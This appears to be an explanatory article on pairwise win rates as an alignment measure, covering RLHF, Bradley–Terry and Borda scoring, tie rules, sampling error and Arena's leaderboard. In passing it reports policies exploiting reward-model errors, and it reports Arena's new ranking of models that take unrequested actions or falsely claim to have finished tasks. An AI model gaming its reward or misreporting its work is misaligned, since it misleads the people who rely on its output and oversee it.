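# Pairwise win rate as a measure of alignment when users disagree

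## Comparing language models whose users want different things

A pairwise win rate is the share of comparisons in which people prefer one language model's response to another's. Companies and researchers use it to score a model's alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour follows what people intend and want. A tester gives two models the same prompt, shows both responses to a person (or to another model acting as a substitute) and counts how often each model's response is preferred. The result is harder to interpret when users disagree about which response is better. If one user wants a short, formal answer and another wants a long, warm one, no single response to the same prompt will please both.

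### Training a model on people's choices

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of writing. At that stage it only continues text, so it makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model gave the right name, then continued with stray facts about the governor of Florida, online gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Further training teaches the model to answer questions, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known part of that training.

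Later work copied a training method from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors to help turn the text predictor GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. The contractors first wrote good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The resulting model is the reference policy, from which the rest of the training starts. A policy is a language model seen as a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses.

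Next, the contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which yielded 6 to 36 pairwise choices per prompt. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Finally, the policy generated responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

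The reward model is only an imperfect stand-in for the contractors, and a policy trained too hard against it drifts towards responses that score well without being good. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. In symbols, they look for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's distribution lies from that of the reference policy π_ref, and λ sets the price of drifting. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in 2023, pursues the same goal without a separate reward model by adjusting the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

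### Why raters choose instead of scoring

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players by asking people to compare clips of behaviour rather than score them. Raters watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, usually within five seconds. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a movement nobody had a ready formula for. Although a mark out of ten would seem to give more information, the researchers found comparisons easier for people to give in some domains and just as useful for learning what they wanted. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, make the more general point that people recognise acceptable behaviour far better than they can describe it.

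Ratings also drift over time. The best evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor writes a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The last option works like a rating because the voter judges the answers against their own standard. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. In the fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both years, the "both are bad" share rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. The same voters grew harsher over time, so changes in who voted cannot explain the whole rise. Yet among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend during 2024. These data come from one platform, and the flat trend covers only eight months, but the standard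 for an "acceptable" answer clearly changed within a year, while the meaning of a choice between two answers stayed about the same.

The winner of a pairwise comparison is only better than the other response, and as Lambert notes, both may be wrong. Some companies have let raters mark how much better the winner was, for instance on an eight-point scale from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. Even then, developers have commonly reduced the rating to a win or loss before fitting the reward model.

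### The Bradley–Terry model

Turning wins and losses into scores requires an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly everyone uses the one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a score s and sets the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B at

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Suppose a short formal answer has a score of 2 and a long warm one has a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that the formal answer will win about 73 comparisons out of 100. Equal scores predict an even split, and a difference of 3 predicts about 95 wins in 100. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. In chess, the difference between two players' Elo ratings similarly predicts how often the stronger one wins.

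Developers fit a reward model by searching for the scores that make the raters' choices most probable. If 73 of 100 raters pick the formal answer, its fitted score will be almost exactly 1 higher than the other answer's.

The formula attributes the other 27 choices to chance. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a rater answers completely at random 10% of the time, reasoning that people make mistakes at a constant rate even when one clip is much better than the other. The predicted probability therefore can't exceed 95%, however large the gap in scores. Both versions treat a minority vote as close to a mistake, and whether that is fair depends on why the minority voted as it did.

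### Noise, differing tasks and conflicting preferences

Very different populations can produce the same 73–27 split, and so the same Bradley–Terry scores. A hundred people might all lean mildly towards the formal answer, each choosing the warm one about a quarter of the time. Or 73 people might want the formal answer every time, and 27 might want the warm one every time.

The first kind of inconsistency is noise. A tired rater misreads a response, or compares two that barely differ, and would choose the other one the next day. Lambert reproduces two ChatGPT replies so similar in content that a preference between them carries little information. Noise shrinks as votes accumulate because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

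Some apparent disagreement comes from the prompts. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, point out that the same user may want a professional tone in a technical discussion and an empathetic one in casual conversation. Pooling the two conversations makes this user's preferences look inconsistent when they aren't. Raters may also understand the task differently. The InstructGPT contractors judged responses to prompts that other people had written, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a contractor could misread what a prompt's author meant. Two contractors with the same taste in summaries will choose differently if one thinks the request came from a schoolchild and the other thinks it came from a lawyer. More context about the task can resolve both kinds of disagreement.

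Users' preferences conflict when one user consistently prefers what another disprefers, and context does not settle the conflict. Lambert gives the example of two replies to someone panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One briskly tells the user to practise a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress, suggests a single run-through and gives the user permission to rest. Some people in that position want the brisk reply and find the other cloying, while others feel dismissed by the brisk one. They would answer the same way next week, so collecting more votes would only measure the split more precisely. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) explain that when one user prefers a formal response and another a casual one, a reward model fitted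 to both users gives the two responses about the same score and serves neither user.

Users can disagree about content as well as tone. Guan and colleagues imagine two people asking what happens after death. One wants a biological account and the other wants the comfort of Christian teaching. Each would rank a reply that mentions biology and religion in general terms below the answer written for them.

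Agreement rates between raters do not show how much disagreement comes from mistakes, ambiguous prompts or real differences in preference. The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had produced none of it agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues considered these rates quite high for such a complex task, but the remaining disagreements, about a quarter of comparisons, could be any mix of the three. The researchers had also screened the first group before hiring it, and they wrote that their method aligned the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and themselves.

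The usual method, as Halpern and colleagues describe it, assumes that raters are interchangeable and that their disagreements are noisy readings of one underlying truth. This has worked well on tasks where raters largely agree. To test the assumption on other tasks, a developer needs more than one comparison from the same rater. With only one comparison per rater, a population that is indifferent between two responses looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the mix of opinions, provided that preferences follow a fairly simple structure.

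### Three ways to score the same model

The most direct measure of how well a new assistant serves users who want different things would be its average reward. This is the mean utility, over all users, of the assistant's responses. Utility is a number for how much a particular user values a response, including how strongly they feel about it. Developers use comparisons because they can't observe utility directly.

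A practical substitute is the score from a single preference model, a scoring function fitted to everybody's comparisons as though they came from one person. The InstructGPT reward model is an example. Once trained, such a model can score millions of responses at little cost and without further help from raters. Research papers tend to use "reward" for both this score and a user's own utility, which makes the two easy to confuse. The score is estimated from pooled choices and may not match any actual user's utility.

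A win rate compares a new assistant with another model, the opponent, without using scores. The developer collects responses from both and counts how often people prefer the new assistant's. This requires no measure of utility or theory of how utilities produce choices, but the result depends on both models.

### How win rates became the usual score

Christiano and colleagues could check their trained agents against the points a game or simulator awarded. Chatbots have no such score, so Ouyang and colleagues made human preference their main measure. They reported how often each model's responses beat those of one fixed opponent, a version of GPT-3 trained only on answers written by contractors. They chose this opponent because it performed near the middle of the models they compared. Their most quoted results were also win rates. People preferred InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 in 85% of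 direct comparisons, and they preferred InstructGPT even when it had 1.3 billion parameters and the original had 175 billion.

In 2023, as new chatbots appeared every few weeks, this kind of scoring became routine. AlpacaEval, a benchmark from researchers at Stanford, automated it by using a language model to judge a new model's responses against those of a fixed opponent and report the win rate. MT-Bench, a set of open-ended, multi-turn questions, also came into use with a language model as judge. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains that language models are used because collecting the same judgements from people would be very costly.

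Chatbot Arena still relies on people to judge the models. Researchers from Berkeley and several other universities launched it in the spring of 2023, and within a year it had collected more than 240,000 votes (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). By the time *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) appeared, the count had passed 3 million and the project had been renamed LMArena. It became Arena in January 2026, so older papers use other names for the same platform. Arena (2026) has since reported more than 82 million votes and over 10 million monthly users.

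According to Arena's *FAQ*, the company fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes that people cast before they learn the models' names, and it ranks models by the resulting scores. These scores can be converted into predicted win rates. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly round-up from a Chinese technology site, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first in early September with 1,507 points and all of the top ten at 1,492 or above. On the usual Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, the first-place model would be expected to beat the tenth at most about 52% of the time. A reader cannot tell from the ranking alone whether voters found the two models' answers much alike or split into camps that liked different ones.

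Small gaps between models' scores have not reduced demand for the scores. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every major AI laboratory uses the leaderboard and that Arena's paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualised revenue. Companies submit unreleased models under code names and use the public's votes to help decide which version to release. Other groups use pairwise comparison for specialised work: Copilot Arena compares code completions inside programmers' own editors, SciArena compares long answers to scientific questions, and *DSArena* (2026) compares complete reports by data-science agents. Lambert cautions that a few thousand training examples can raise a model's scores on AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Arena without improving its performance on harder tasks.

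In October 2026, Arena began to separate alignment from general preference by adding an alignment ranking (IT之家, *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, 2026). The ranking measures whether a model takes actions the user did not ask for, attributes statements to the wrong source or falsely claims to have finished a task. Hardly anyone wants an assistant that does these things, so the ranking covers a part of alignment where users' preferences seldom conflict.

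## What a win rate measures and the argument for it

AlpacaEval's percentages and the ones implied by Arena's scores are estimates of the same kind of quantity. For a policy π and an opponent π′, the win rate is

W(π, π′) = E_x E_u E_{y ~ π(·|x), y′ ~ π′(·|x)} [ P(u prefers y to y′ | x) ]

where each E is an average. To estimate W, a tester picks a prompt x at random, picks a user u at random, has each model answer the prompt once, and asks the user to choose between the answers y and y′. W is the probability that the user chooses π's answer, plus half the probability that they call it a tie. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, write the quantity in nearly the same way, but they fold the users into one preference probability for each pair of responses. Keeping the users separate makes it easier to see how many decisions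 go into the number.

### Who chooses the averages

Suppose a model wins 80% of comparisons on coding prompts and 40% on everyday conversation. On an even mix of the two, its win rate is 60%. If only a fifth of the prompts involve code, its win rate is 48%, so it loses more often than it wins, although neither its behaviour nor anyone's preferences have changed. A benchmark's designers set this mix when they choose the prompts, while on Chatbot Arena it depends on what visitors ask.

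The mix of users also affects the win rate. If 73 users in 100 want a formal answer and 27 want a warm one, a model that is always formal beats a model that is always warm 73% of the time. If only 40% of raters want formality, the formal model wins 40% of the time. Whoever recruits the raters determines this mix, often without meaning to.

The formula also treats users and prompts as drawn separately, so that any user might submit any prompt. That fits InstructGPT's contractors, who judged answers to other people's prompts. Arena's visitors judge answers to their own prompts, so its average is over the pairs of user and prompt that actually occur. If every vote counts equally, someone who votes fifty times has fifty times the weight of someone who votes once.

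A win rate averages over responses because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Testers control this variation through the settings that determine how random the output is.

The tester also picks the opponent. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) mostly use the reference policy, so W measures improvement over the model's starting point. They point out that AlpacaEval-style tests instead use a strong model such as GPT-4. A 60% win rate is much harder to achieve against a strong opponent than against a weak one.

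### The 50% point and ties

When ties count as half a win, two models' win rates against each other add up to 100%, and a model compared with itself scores 50%. The break-even point is therefore 50%, where users choose each model equally often but may still find their answers different.

Other ways of counting ties lose this property. In the invented results below, two models each face the same opponent in 100 comparisons.

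| | Wins | Losses | Ties | Ties count half | Ties discarded | Ties count as losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 45 | 25 | 30 | 60% | 64% | 45% |
| Model B | 55 | 40 | 5 | 57.5% | 58% | 55% |

Model A leads under the first two rules and trails under the third. Under the third rule, it also appears to lose to an opponent, even though it wins almost twice as often as it loses against that opponent. When ties count as losses, a model that always gives the same answer would score 0% against itself.

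All three rules are in use. Sriraman and Block count a tie as half a win, as does *ORAV* (2026), a benchmark for systems that generate video with sound. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) divides a response's wins by the sum of its wins and losses, which leaves ties out. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), which compares AI research agents by their task scores, counts ties in the denominator but not as wins, so a tie lowers the win rate as much as a loss does. The rule makes little difference there, because only 4 of 168 pairs of agents tied on one benchmark and 6 of 189 on the other.

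Ties are far more common when people judge chatbots. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined three sets of Chatbot Arena votes, about 160,000 in all, and found that 30–40% were draws. At that rate, the choice of rule for counting ties can change a win rate by fifteen points or more, as it does for Model A.

A draw can be read as evidence that two models are equally good. The Davidson model, an extension of Bradley–Terry that gives ties their own probability, builds in this reading. In *ORAV*'s version, systems with scores λ_i and λ_k tie with a probability proportional to ν·e^((λ_i+λ_k)/2), while the two possible wins have probabilities proportional to e^λ_i and e^λ_k. The constant ν sets how common ties are overall, and ties are most likely when the scores are equal. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) presents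 the Davidson model as the explicit treatment of ties and calls splitting them half-and-half a heuristic.

Tang and colleagues found that draws depend much more on the prompt than on the models. Draws were about equally common whatever the gap between two models' ratings, falling slightly only at the widest gaps. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. The easiest prompts were 37% more likely to end in a draw, and the most objective ones 35% more likely. On the most subjective prompts, voters were more likely than usual to pick a winner. When the researchers stopped adjusting the models' ratings after a draw, the ratings predicted later votes (including draws) 0.5–3% better on average, depending on the rating system.

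This is a reason to be careful about inferring ability from ties, but it does not settle how to count them in a win rate. Discarding ties removes easy and objective prompts more often than others, which shifts the prompt mix towards subjective questions, where users are most likely to disagree. The win rate then measures the probability that users choose the new model when they have a preference. Counting each tie as half a win keeps every prompt in the average. It requires only a record that this user had no preference between these two answers, not a belief that the models are equally able.

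### Sampling error

A tester sees a limited number of comparisons, so the measured figure will differ from W by chance. If the n comparisons are independent and each has a winner, the standard error is

SE = √( W(1 − W) / n )

and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way. A win rate of 60% from 100 comparisons has a standard error of 4.9 points, so its interval runs from just over 50% to just under 70%. With 1,000 comparisons, the interval is about three points either way. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. Half-credit for ties makes the error a little smaller, because a score of one half is never far from the average: for Model A it is 4.1 points.

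*Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) reports a typical small human test. A new training method had a win rate of 39.1% among 107 people, with an interval from 29.9% to 48.3%, more than 18 points wide. The participants chose from a list of answers by several differently trained models, so 39.1% is not a losing score, although it would be if there were only two models.

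The standard error formula is unreliable for small samples. A model that wins ten comparisons out of ten gets a standard error of zero, as if its true win rate were known exactly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 sets of test results with known success rates. Even with 100 data points, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that still works near 0% and 100%. For ten wins out of ten, the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%.

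A larger error arises when comparisons are not independent. Suppose 20 users judge 50 pairs each, and 12 of them always prefer model A while the other 8 always prefer model B. Model A's win rate is 60%, but the 1,000 votes represent only 20 separate opinions. The formula treats the votes as independent and gives a standard error of 1.5 points, while the true standard error is about 11 points. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, deals with this by resampling whole groups of related results instead of single ones. The same approach works for users if the tester resamples people and keeps each person's votes together. Bowyer and colleagues warn that the usual corrections for grouped data also fail when the sample is small.

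*Distortion of AI Alignment* has a mathematical version of the same point. It bounds the error of measured win rates when n users each judge d pairs. The main term of the bound shrinks in proportion to

1 / √( n · min{1, d·μ²} )

where μ is the probability with which the least-sampled response enters a comparison. Once d reaches 1/μ², more votes from the same people do not lower the bound, and only more people will. Where users' preferences conflict, a tester with money for 1,000 votes therefore learns more about the population from 1,000 people than from 20.

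Error bars on automated benchmarks do not account for variation in which users are sampled. According to *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026), the standard error bars for AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark, treat each prompt as an independent sample. With one language model as the judge, those bars reflect the designers' choice of prompts.

### Why comparisons suit users who disagree

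To compute an average reward, a developer has to put different people's utilities on one scale. Suppose Ana rates a formal answer 9 out of 10 and a warm one 6, while Ben rates them 2 and 8. The warm answer wins by 14 to 11. But Ben may use more of the scale than Ana does. If his ratings would be 5 and 7 on Ana's scale, the formal answer wins by 14 to 13. The developer can't tell from either person's choices which set of numbers is right.

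A win rate avoids the problem because each person compares the answers only by their own standard. Ana prefers one answer and Ben prefers the other, so the result is 50% whichever scale Ben uses. It also does not matter if one of them is a harsh marker, or becomes harsher over the years, as Chatbot Arena's voters did.

Sriraman and Block go further, arguing that because developers never observe a true numerical reward, it is unclear whether comparisons contain any such number beyond the order of the responses. They call the average of this unseen reward "a somewhat artificial construct". Doubling all of a reward model's scores would double the average without changing which response wins any comparison. Their argument concerns a single scoring function, but it is stronger with many users, because each user would need their own scale and a way to convert it to everyone else's.

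A win rate also doesn't require users to share a ranking of responses, whereas the Bradley–Terry model assumes a single set of scores. Schweisthal and colleagues point out that the win rate is well defined without that model, as long as the data show how often people prefer one response to another. Even if Ana and Ben rank answers in opposite orders, the share of users who prefer each answer is still well defined.

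A win rate counts every choice the same, whether the user cares a great deal or hardly at all. So although it avoids a common scale, it isn't neutral between people, because counting choices equally is a decision about how to weigh users against one another, much like one person, one vote. This rule is easy to apply and hard to manipulate by exaggerating, and many people would consider it fair. It still needs its own defence, because the absence of a common scale doesn't show that everyone's stakes are equal.

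### Zhang and Ranganath's theorem

The most ambitious argument for win rates is a uniqueness proof. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) start from the process that generates preference data. They ask which scores for a language model respect the two kinds of information in that data: what people prefer and how common each situation is.

Respecting preferences, or preference-consistency, requires that the credit a response gets in a single comparison rise with the probability that people prefer it to its rival. A response that 80% of raters would choose gets more credit than one that 60% would choose. The comparison's subject matter and the response's length can affect the credit only by changing what people prefer.

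Prevalence-consistency governs how the credits from single comparisons add up. It has three parts, one for each thing that varies:

- Prompts count in proportion to how often they occur.
- The model's own responses count in proportion to how often the model gives them.
- The opponent's responses count in proportion to how often the opponent gives them.

Together, these three requirements force the score to be an ordinary weighted average over prompts and over both models' responses. Preference-consistency then fixes what goes inside the average: some increasing function of the probability of winning. The only scores left are those of the form

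E_x E_{y ~ π(·|x), y′ ~ π′(·|x)} [ h( P(y preferred to y′ | x) ) ]

where h is a strictly increasing function. Zhang and Ranganath call this an h-win rate. The ordinary win rate is the case in which h leaves the probability unchanged.

The function h converts a probability of winning into points, and the choice of h can change which model ranks higher. Suppose Model C wins 60% of the time on each of two equally common prompts, while Model D wins 95% on one and 35% on the other. The ordinary win rate puts D ahead, by 65% to 60%. If h instead rises steeply around 50% and is almost flat elsewhere, a model gets nearly full points for winning a majority on a prompt and nearly none for losing one. C then wins comfortably, because most people prefer its answer on both prompts. If h is the logarithm of the odds of winning, and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the h-win rate equals average reward up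 to a constant.

### Testing the premises

The theorem therefore singles out a family of scores, but it does not show that the plain percentage on a leaderboard is the right member, or which opponent to use. Two researchers can accept every premise, choose different functions h or different opponents, and rank the same models in opposite orders. The theorem does rule out any score that departs from averaging or that rewards something other than being preferred.

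Some of those excluded scores have sensible uses. One disastrous answer in a thousand replies lowers a model's ordinary win rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point. A hospital might want to count that answer far more heavily than its frequency suggests, and it would be right to do so, even though this breaks the second part of prevalence-consistency. The premises suit a tester who wants to know what usually happens to a typical user.

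The assumption matters most when users' preferences conflict, though Zhang and Ranganath don't make the following argument themselves. Their formula has no separate variable for users. The simplest way to include them is to treat the user as part of the prompt, so that "Ana asks about sleep" and "Ben asks about sleep" are two different prompts. Prevalence-consistency then requires users, too, to count in proportion to how common they are. The premises therefore already contain a linear average over users, so the theorem can't be used to argue for one.

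In a population with three equally common types of user, model E wins 80% of comparisons judged by the first type, 80% by the second and 20% by the third. Model F wins 55% with each type. The overall win rate is 60% for E and 55% for F. Someone who wants to protect the worst-off users would compare the lowest figures, 20% and 55%, and choose F. A model's lowest figure is not an h-win rate, because it ignores how many users are doing well.

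Changing h does not fix this, even if the new h gives extra credit for raising low probabilities. If each user would always make the same choice between the same two answers, every probability is 0 or 1, so changing h only changes the points for a win and for a loss, and E stays ahead of F. Applying h to the pooled share of users on each prompt doesn't help either, because that share is 67% whether the same user loses on every prompt or the three take turns losing.

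Whether this counts against the theorem depends on what the score is for. A company that wants to predict how often a randomly chosen customer will prefer its new model needs the average that the premises describe. A public body that must serve everyone acceptably has a different aim, so the theorem gives it no reason to adopt a win rate.

### Training on win rate

If an h-win rate is the right way to evaluate a model, it seems natural to train on one too. Zhang and Ranganath sort training methods by whether they do so. Standard RLHF does, because average reward is linked to the odds of winning. So does Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that performs well against every opponent. DPO does not, and neither does supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses, which trains the model to imitate the winner of each pair. They prove that every method that optimises a win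 rate has two theoretical advantages that DPO and this kind of fine-tuning lack.

Zhang and Ranganath found that methods that optimised a win rate directly underperformed in experiments despite their theoretical advantages, and they attribute this to the difficulty of the optimisation. How much training had improved a model's own objective predicted its performance better than the choices that determine the ideal solution, which in a win-rate objective include h and the penalty for drifting from the reference policy. If a test had 100 prompts, with one independent comparison for each, a win rate near 50% would have a standard error of five percentage points, so the general pattern would be more reliable than any small gap between two methods.

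Improving a win rate directly is hard for a reason familiar in reinforcement learning. The algorithm has to identify which of many thousands of word choices to make more likely, using only noisy verdicts on whole responses. DPO and imitation use a fixed set of texts, which makes each training step steadier, though the target is less exact. Zhang and Ranganath recommend both bringing methods like DPO closer to a win-rate objective and finding better ways to optimise the win rate itself. Their result gives developers no reason to stop measuring win rates, but a developer may well get a higher win rate by training on something else.

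Best-of-N sampling can also raise a win rate without further training. The model writes N responses to a prompt, and the user receives only the best. If a user could pick their favourite of four responses and then compare it with a fifth from the same model, the favourite would win 80% of the time, ties aside, because each of the five is equally likely to be the best. In general the figure is N/(N + 1).

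In practice a reward model picks the response, and its mistakes matter more as N grows. Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-N achieves the best possible win rate under mild conditions, provided that the reward model usually gets comparisons right and the developer tunes N. When N is too large, the method starts to select responses that score well because of the reward model's errors. Schweisthal and colleagues measured the effect on school mathematics problems, where answers are either right or wrong. When one reward model chose among 256 responses from the small model Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower than with a single response. With a different reward model, it was 3.1 points higher.

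## How a single preference model differs from a win rate

More training data reduces some of a reward model's errors, but when users' preferences conflict, its scores can disagree with a win rate even with unlimited data. This is because a single set of Bradley–Terry scores places every answer on one scale, and a divided population's choices often don't fit on one.

Suppose users choose among three answers to a prompt, and 55% of them rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, while the other 45% rank them B, C, A. Users always choose the answer they rank higher. A beats both B and C by 55% to 45%, and B beats C every time because both groups prefer it.

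A therefore wins both of its head-to-head contests. Yet a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons puts B first. If A's score is set at 0, the best-fitting scores are 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C, which give these predictions:

| Comparison | Users who prefer the first answer | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 37% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% |
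| B against C | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are wrong, and the first has the wrong winner. But the predictions exactly match the votes on average win rate over the two opponents, which is 55% for A, 72.5% for B and 22.5% for C. B comes first because of its unanimous win over C. Without C, the fitted model would put A ahead of B by 0.20.

An item's average win rate over a whole field of opponents is its Borda score. People use "win rate" both for this average and for a single head-to-head result, such as InstructGPT's 85% against GPT-3, although the two can rank the same pair of answers in opposite orders. If one policy always gave answer B and another always gave answer A, the fitted scores would favour the first policy, but its win rate against the second would be only 45%.

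Training can turn a small lead in score into a large difference in behaviour. With the usual penalty for drifting from the reference policy, the ideal trained policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's score and λ is the strength of the penalty, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If λ is 0.1 and the reference policy gives A and B equally often, the trained policy will give B about 200 times as often as A, even though most users prefer A.

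### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda score

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) showed that this happens in RLHF whenever something missing from the data, such as the rater's identity, affects people's choices. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof for an idealised case with unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for every response. Both responses in each pair come from the same distribution D. Let P(y ≻ z) be the share of users who prefer y to z, and let σ be the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry formula. Fitting the model means finding the scores r that minimise

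L(r) = −E_{y,z ~ D} [ P(y ≻ z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)) ]

If the score of one response y rises slightly, this loss changes at the rate

∂L/∂r(y) = D(y) · E_{z ~ D} [ σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z) ]

Inside the brackets is the predicted probability that y beats z, minus the actual one. At the minimum, the rate must be zero for every response, which gives the first-order condition

E_z [ P(y ≻ z) ] = E_z [ σ(r(y) − r(z)) ]

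The left side is y's Borda score. The right side depends on y only through its fitted score r(y) and increases with r(y), so ranking responses by Borda score or by fitted score gives the same order.

If a response wins more often than its score predicts, a higher score would fit the data better, and if it wins less often, a lower score would. At the best fit, each response's total predicted wins therefore equal its total actual wins, but the predictions for individual pairs may not match the actual results.

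The proof assumes that the best-fitting scores are finite. If everyone preferred one response to all the others, its score could rise without limit. The proof also assumes that both responses in each pair come from the same distribution. If one response were compared mostly with strong responses and another mostly with weak ones, each response's predicted wins would still equal its actual wins, but the order of the scores could differ from the Borda order.

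This result also holds for DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that DPO follows the Borda order. Relative to the reference policy, it raises the probability of the responses with the highest Borda scores the most.

The order does change if developers reduce several raters' votes on a pair to a single majority verdict before fitting the model. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects do this. After this step, the scores rank responses by the number of majority contests they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. In the example, A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first.

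### What the Bradley–Terry formula adds

The formula also predicts win rates that nobody has measured. Zhang and Ranganath give an example in which A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. The odds are 1.5 to 1 and 2.33 to 1. Bradley–Terry multiplies them to get 3.5 to 1, so it predicts that A beats C about 78% of the time.

The two measured results don't imply this, because if every user has a consistent ranking, the true figure for A against C could be anything from 30% to 100%. It would be 100% if 40% of users ranked the answers B, A, C, another 30% ranked them A, B, C and the remaining 30% ranked them A, C, B. It would be 30% if 40% ranked them B, C, A, another 30% ranked them A, B, C and the remaining 30% ranked them C, A, B. In the second case, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce.

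Zhang and Ranganath prove that when the Bradley–Terry formula holds, the same policy is best whichever opponent and increasing function h the measure uses. Under the formula, an answer's chance of beating any rival rises with its score, so the highest-scoring answer does best against every rival. Converting these chances into points with an increasing h does not change which answer does best.

The result applies only to the best possible policy when there is no penalty for drifting from the reference policy. Two measures can still rank imperfect models differently. With a drift penalty, the choice of h also affects how far training moves the policy. When the formula fails, even the best policy depends on the measure. In the three-answer example, the best policy is always giving A against an opponent that gives B, but always giving B against an opponent that gives C.

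### Near-duplicates and the sampling of pairs

The Borda score is an average over the sampled responses, so it depends on which responses are sampled and how often each appears. Suppose A and B make up equal shares of the sample and C makes up the rest. The fitted model ranks A first if C's share is below 10% and B first if it is above 10%, even if nobody's opinion of any answer changes.

Language models can easily cause such a shift, since they often give the same answer in several wordings. A leads if C appears in one wording that makes up 5% of the samples, but B leads if the model generates three wordings of C at 5% each. Shirali and colleagues construct a case where a smaller change is enough, in which two equally common types of user have opposite favourites. When a third response's share of the samples rises from 2% to 4%, DPO reverses the order of the two favourites, even with unlimited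 comparisons.

Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that represents each response as a point in space and weights it by the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response. Responses in crowded regions therefore get less weight. Three wordings of C would divide roughly the weight that one wording had, so near-copies would barely affect the scores. The developer still has to decide what counts as close, and C's total weight still determines whether A or B comes first, however many wordings share it.

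### How Arena computes its scores

Arena, formerly LMArena, scores whole models instead of single answers. Chiang and colleagues begin with a win matrix, a table of the head-to-head win rate for every pair of models, and reduce it to one Bradley–Terry score per model.

The platform shows some pairs more often than others. In 2024 it favoured pairs where one more vote would most reduce uncertainty. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), it may now show new and leading models more often. To compensate, the fit divides each vote's weight by the probability of showing that pair. A vote on a pair shown a tenth as often counts ten times as much, so all pairs carry equal weight overall. The proof above then applies, so before any further adjustments, the scores rank models by their average win rate against the rest of the list.

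Arena states that this reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities. Reweighting can correct for pairs that rarely meet, but not for pairs that never do. For example, Arena may retire a model when a newer one in the same series appears, and a model released afterwards will never face the retired one. Arena then has to infer the missing result from the Bradley–Terry formula. *The Leaderboard Illusion* identified such retirements as one cause of unreliable rankings.

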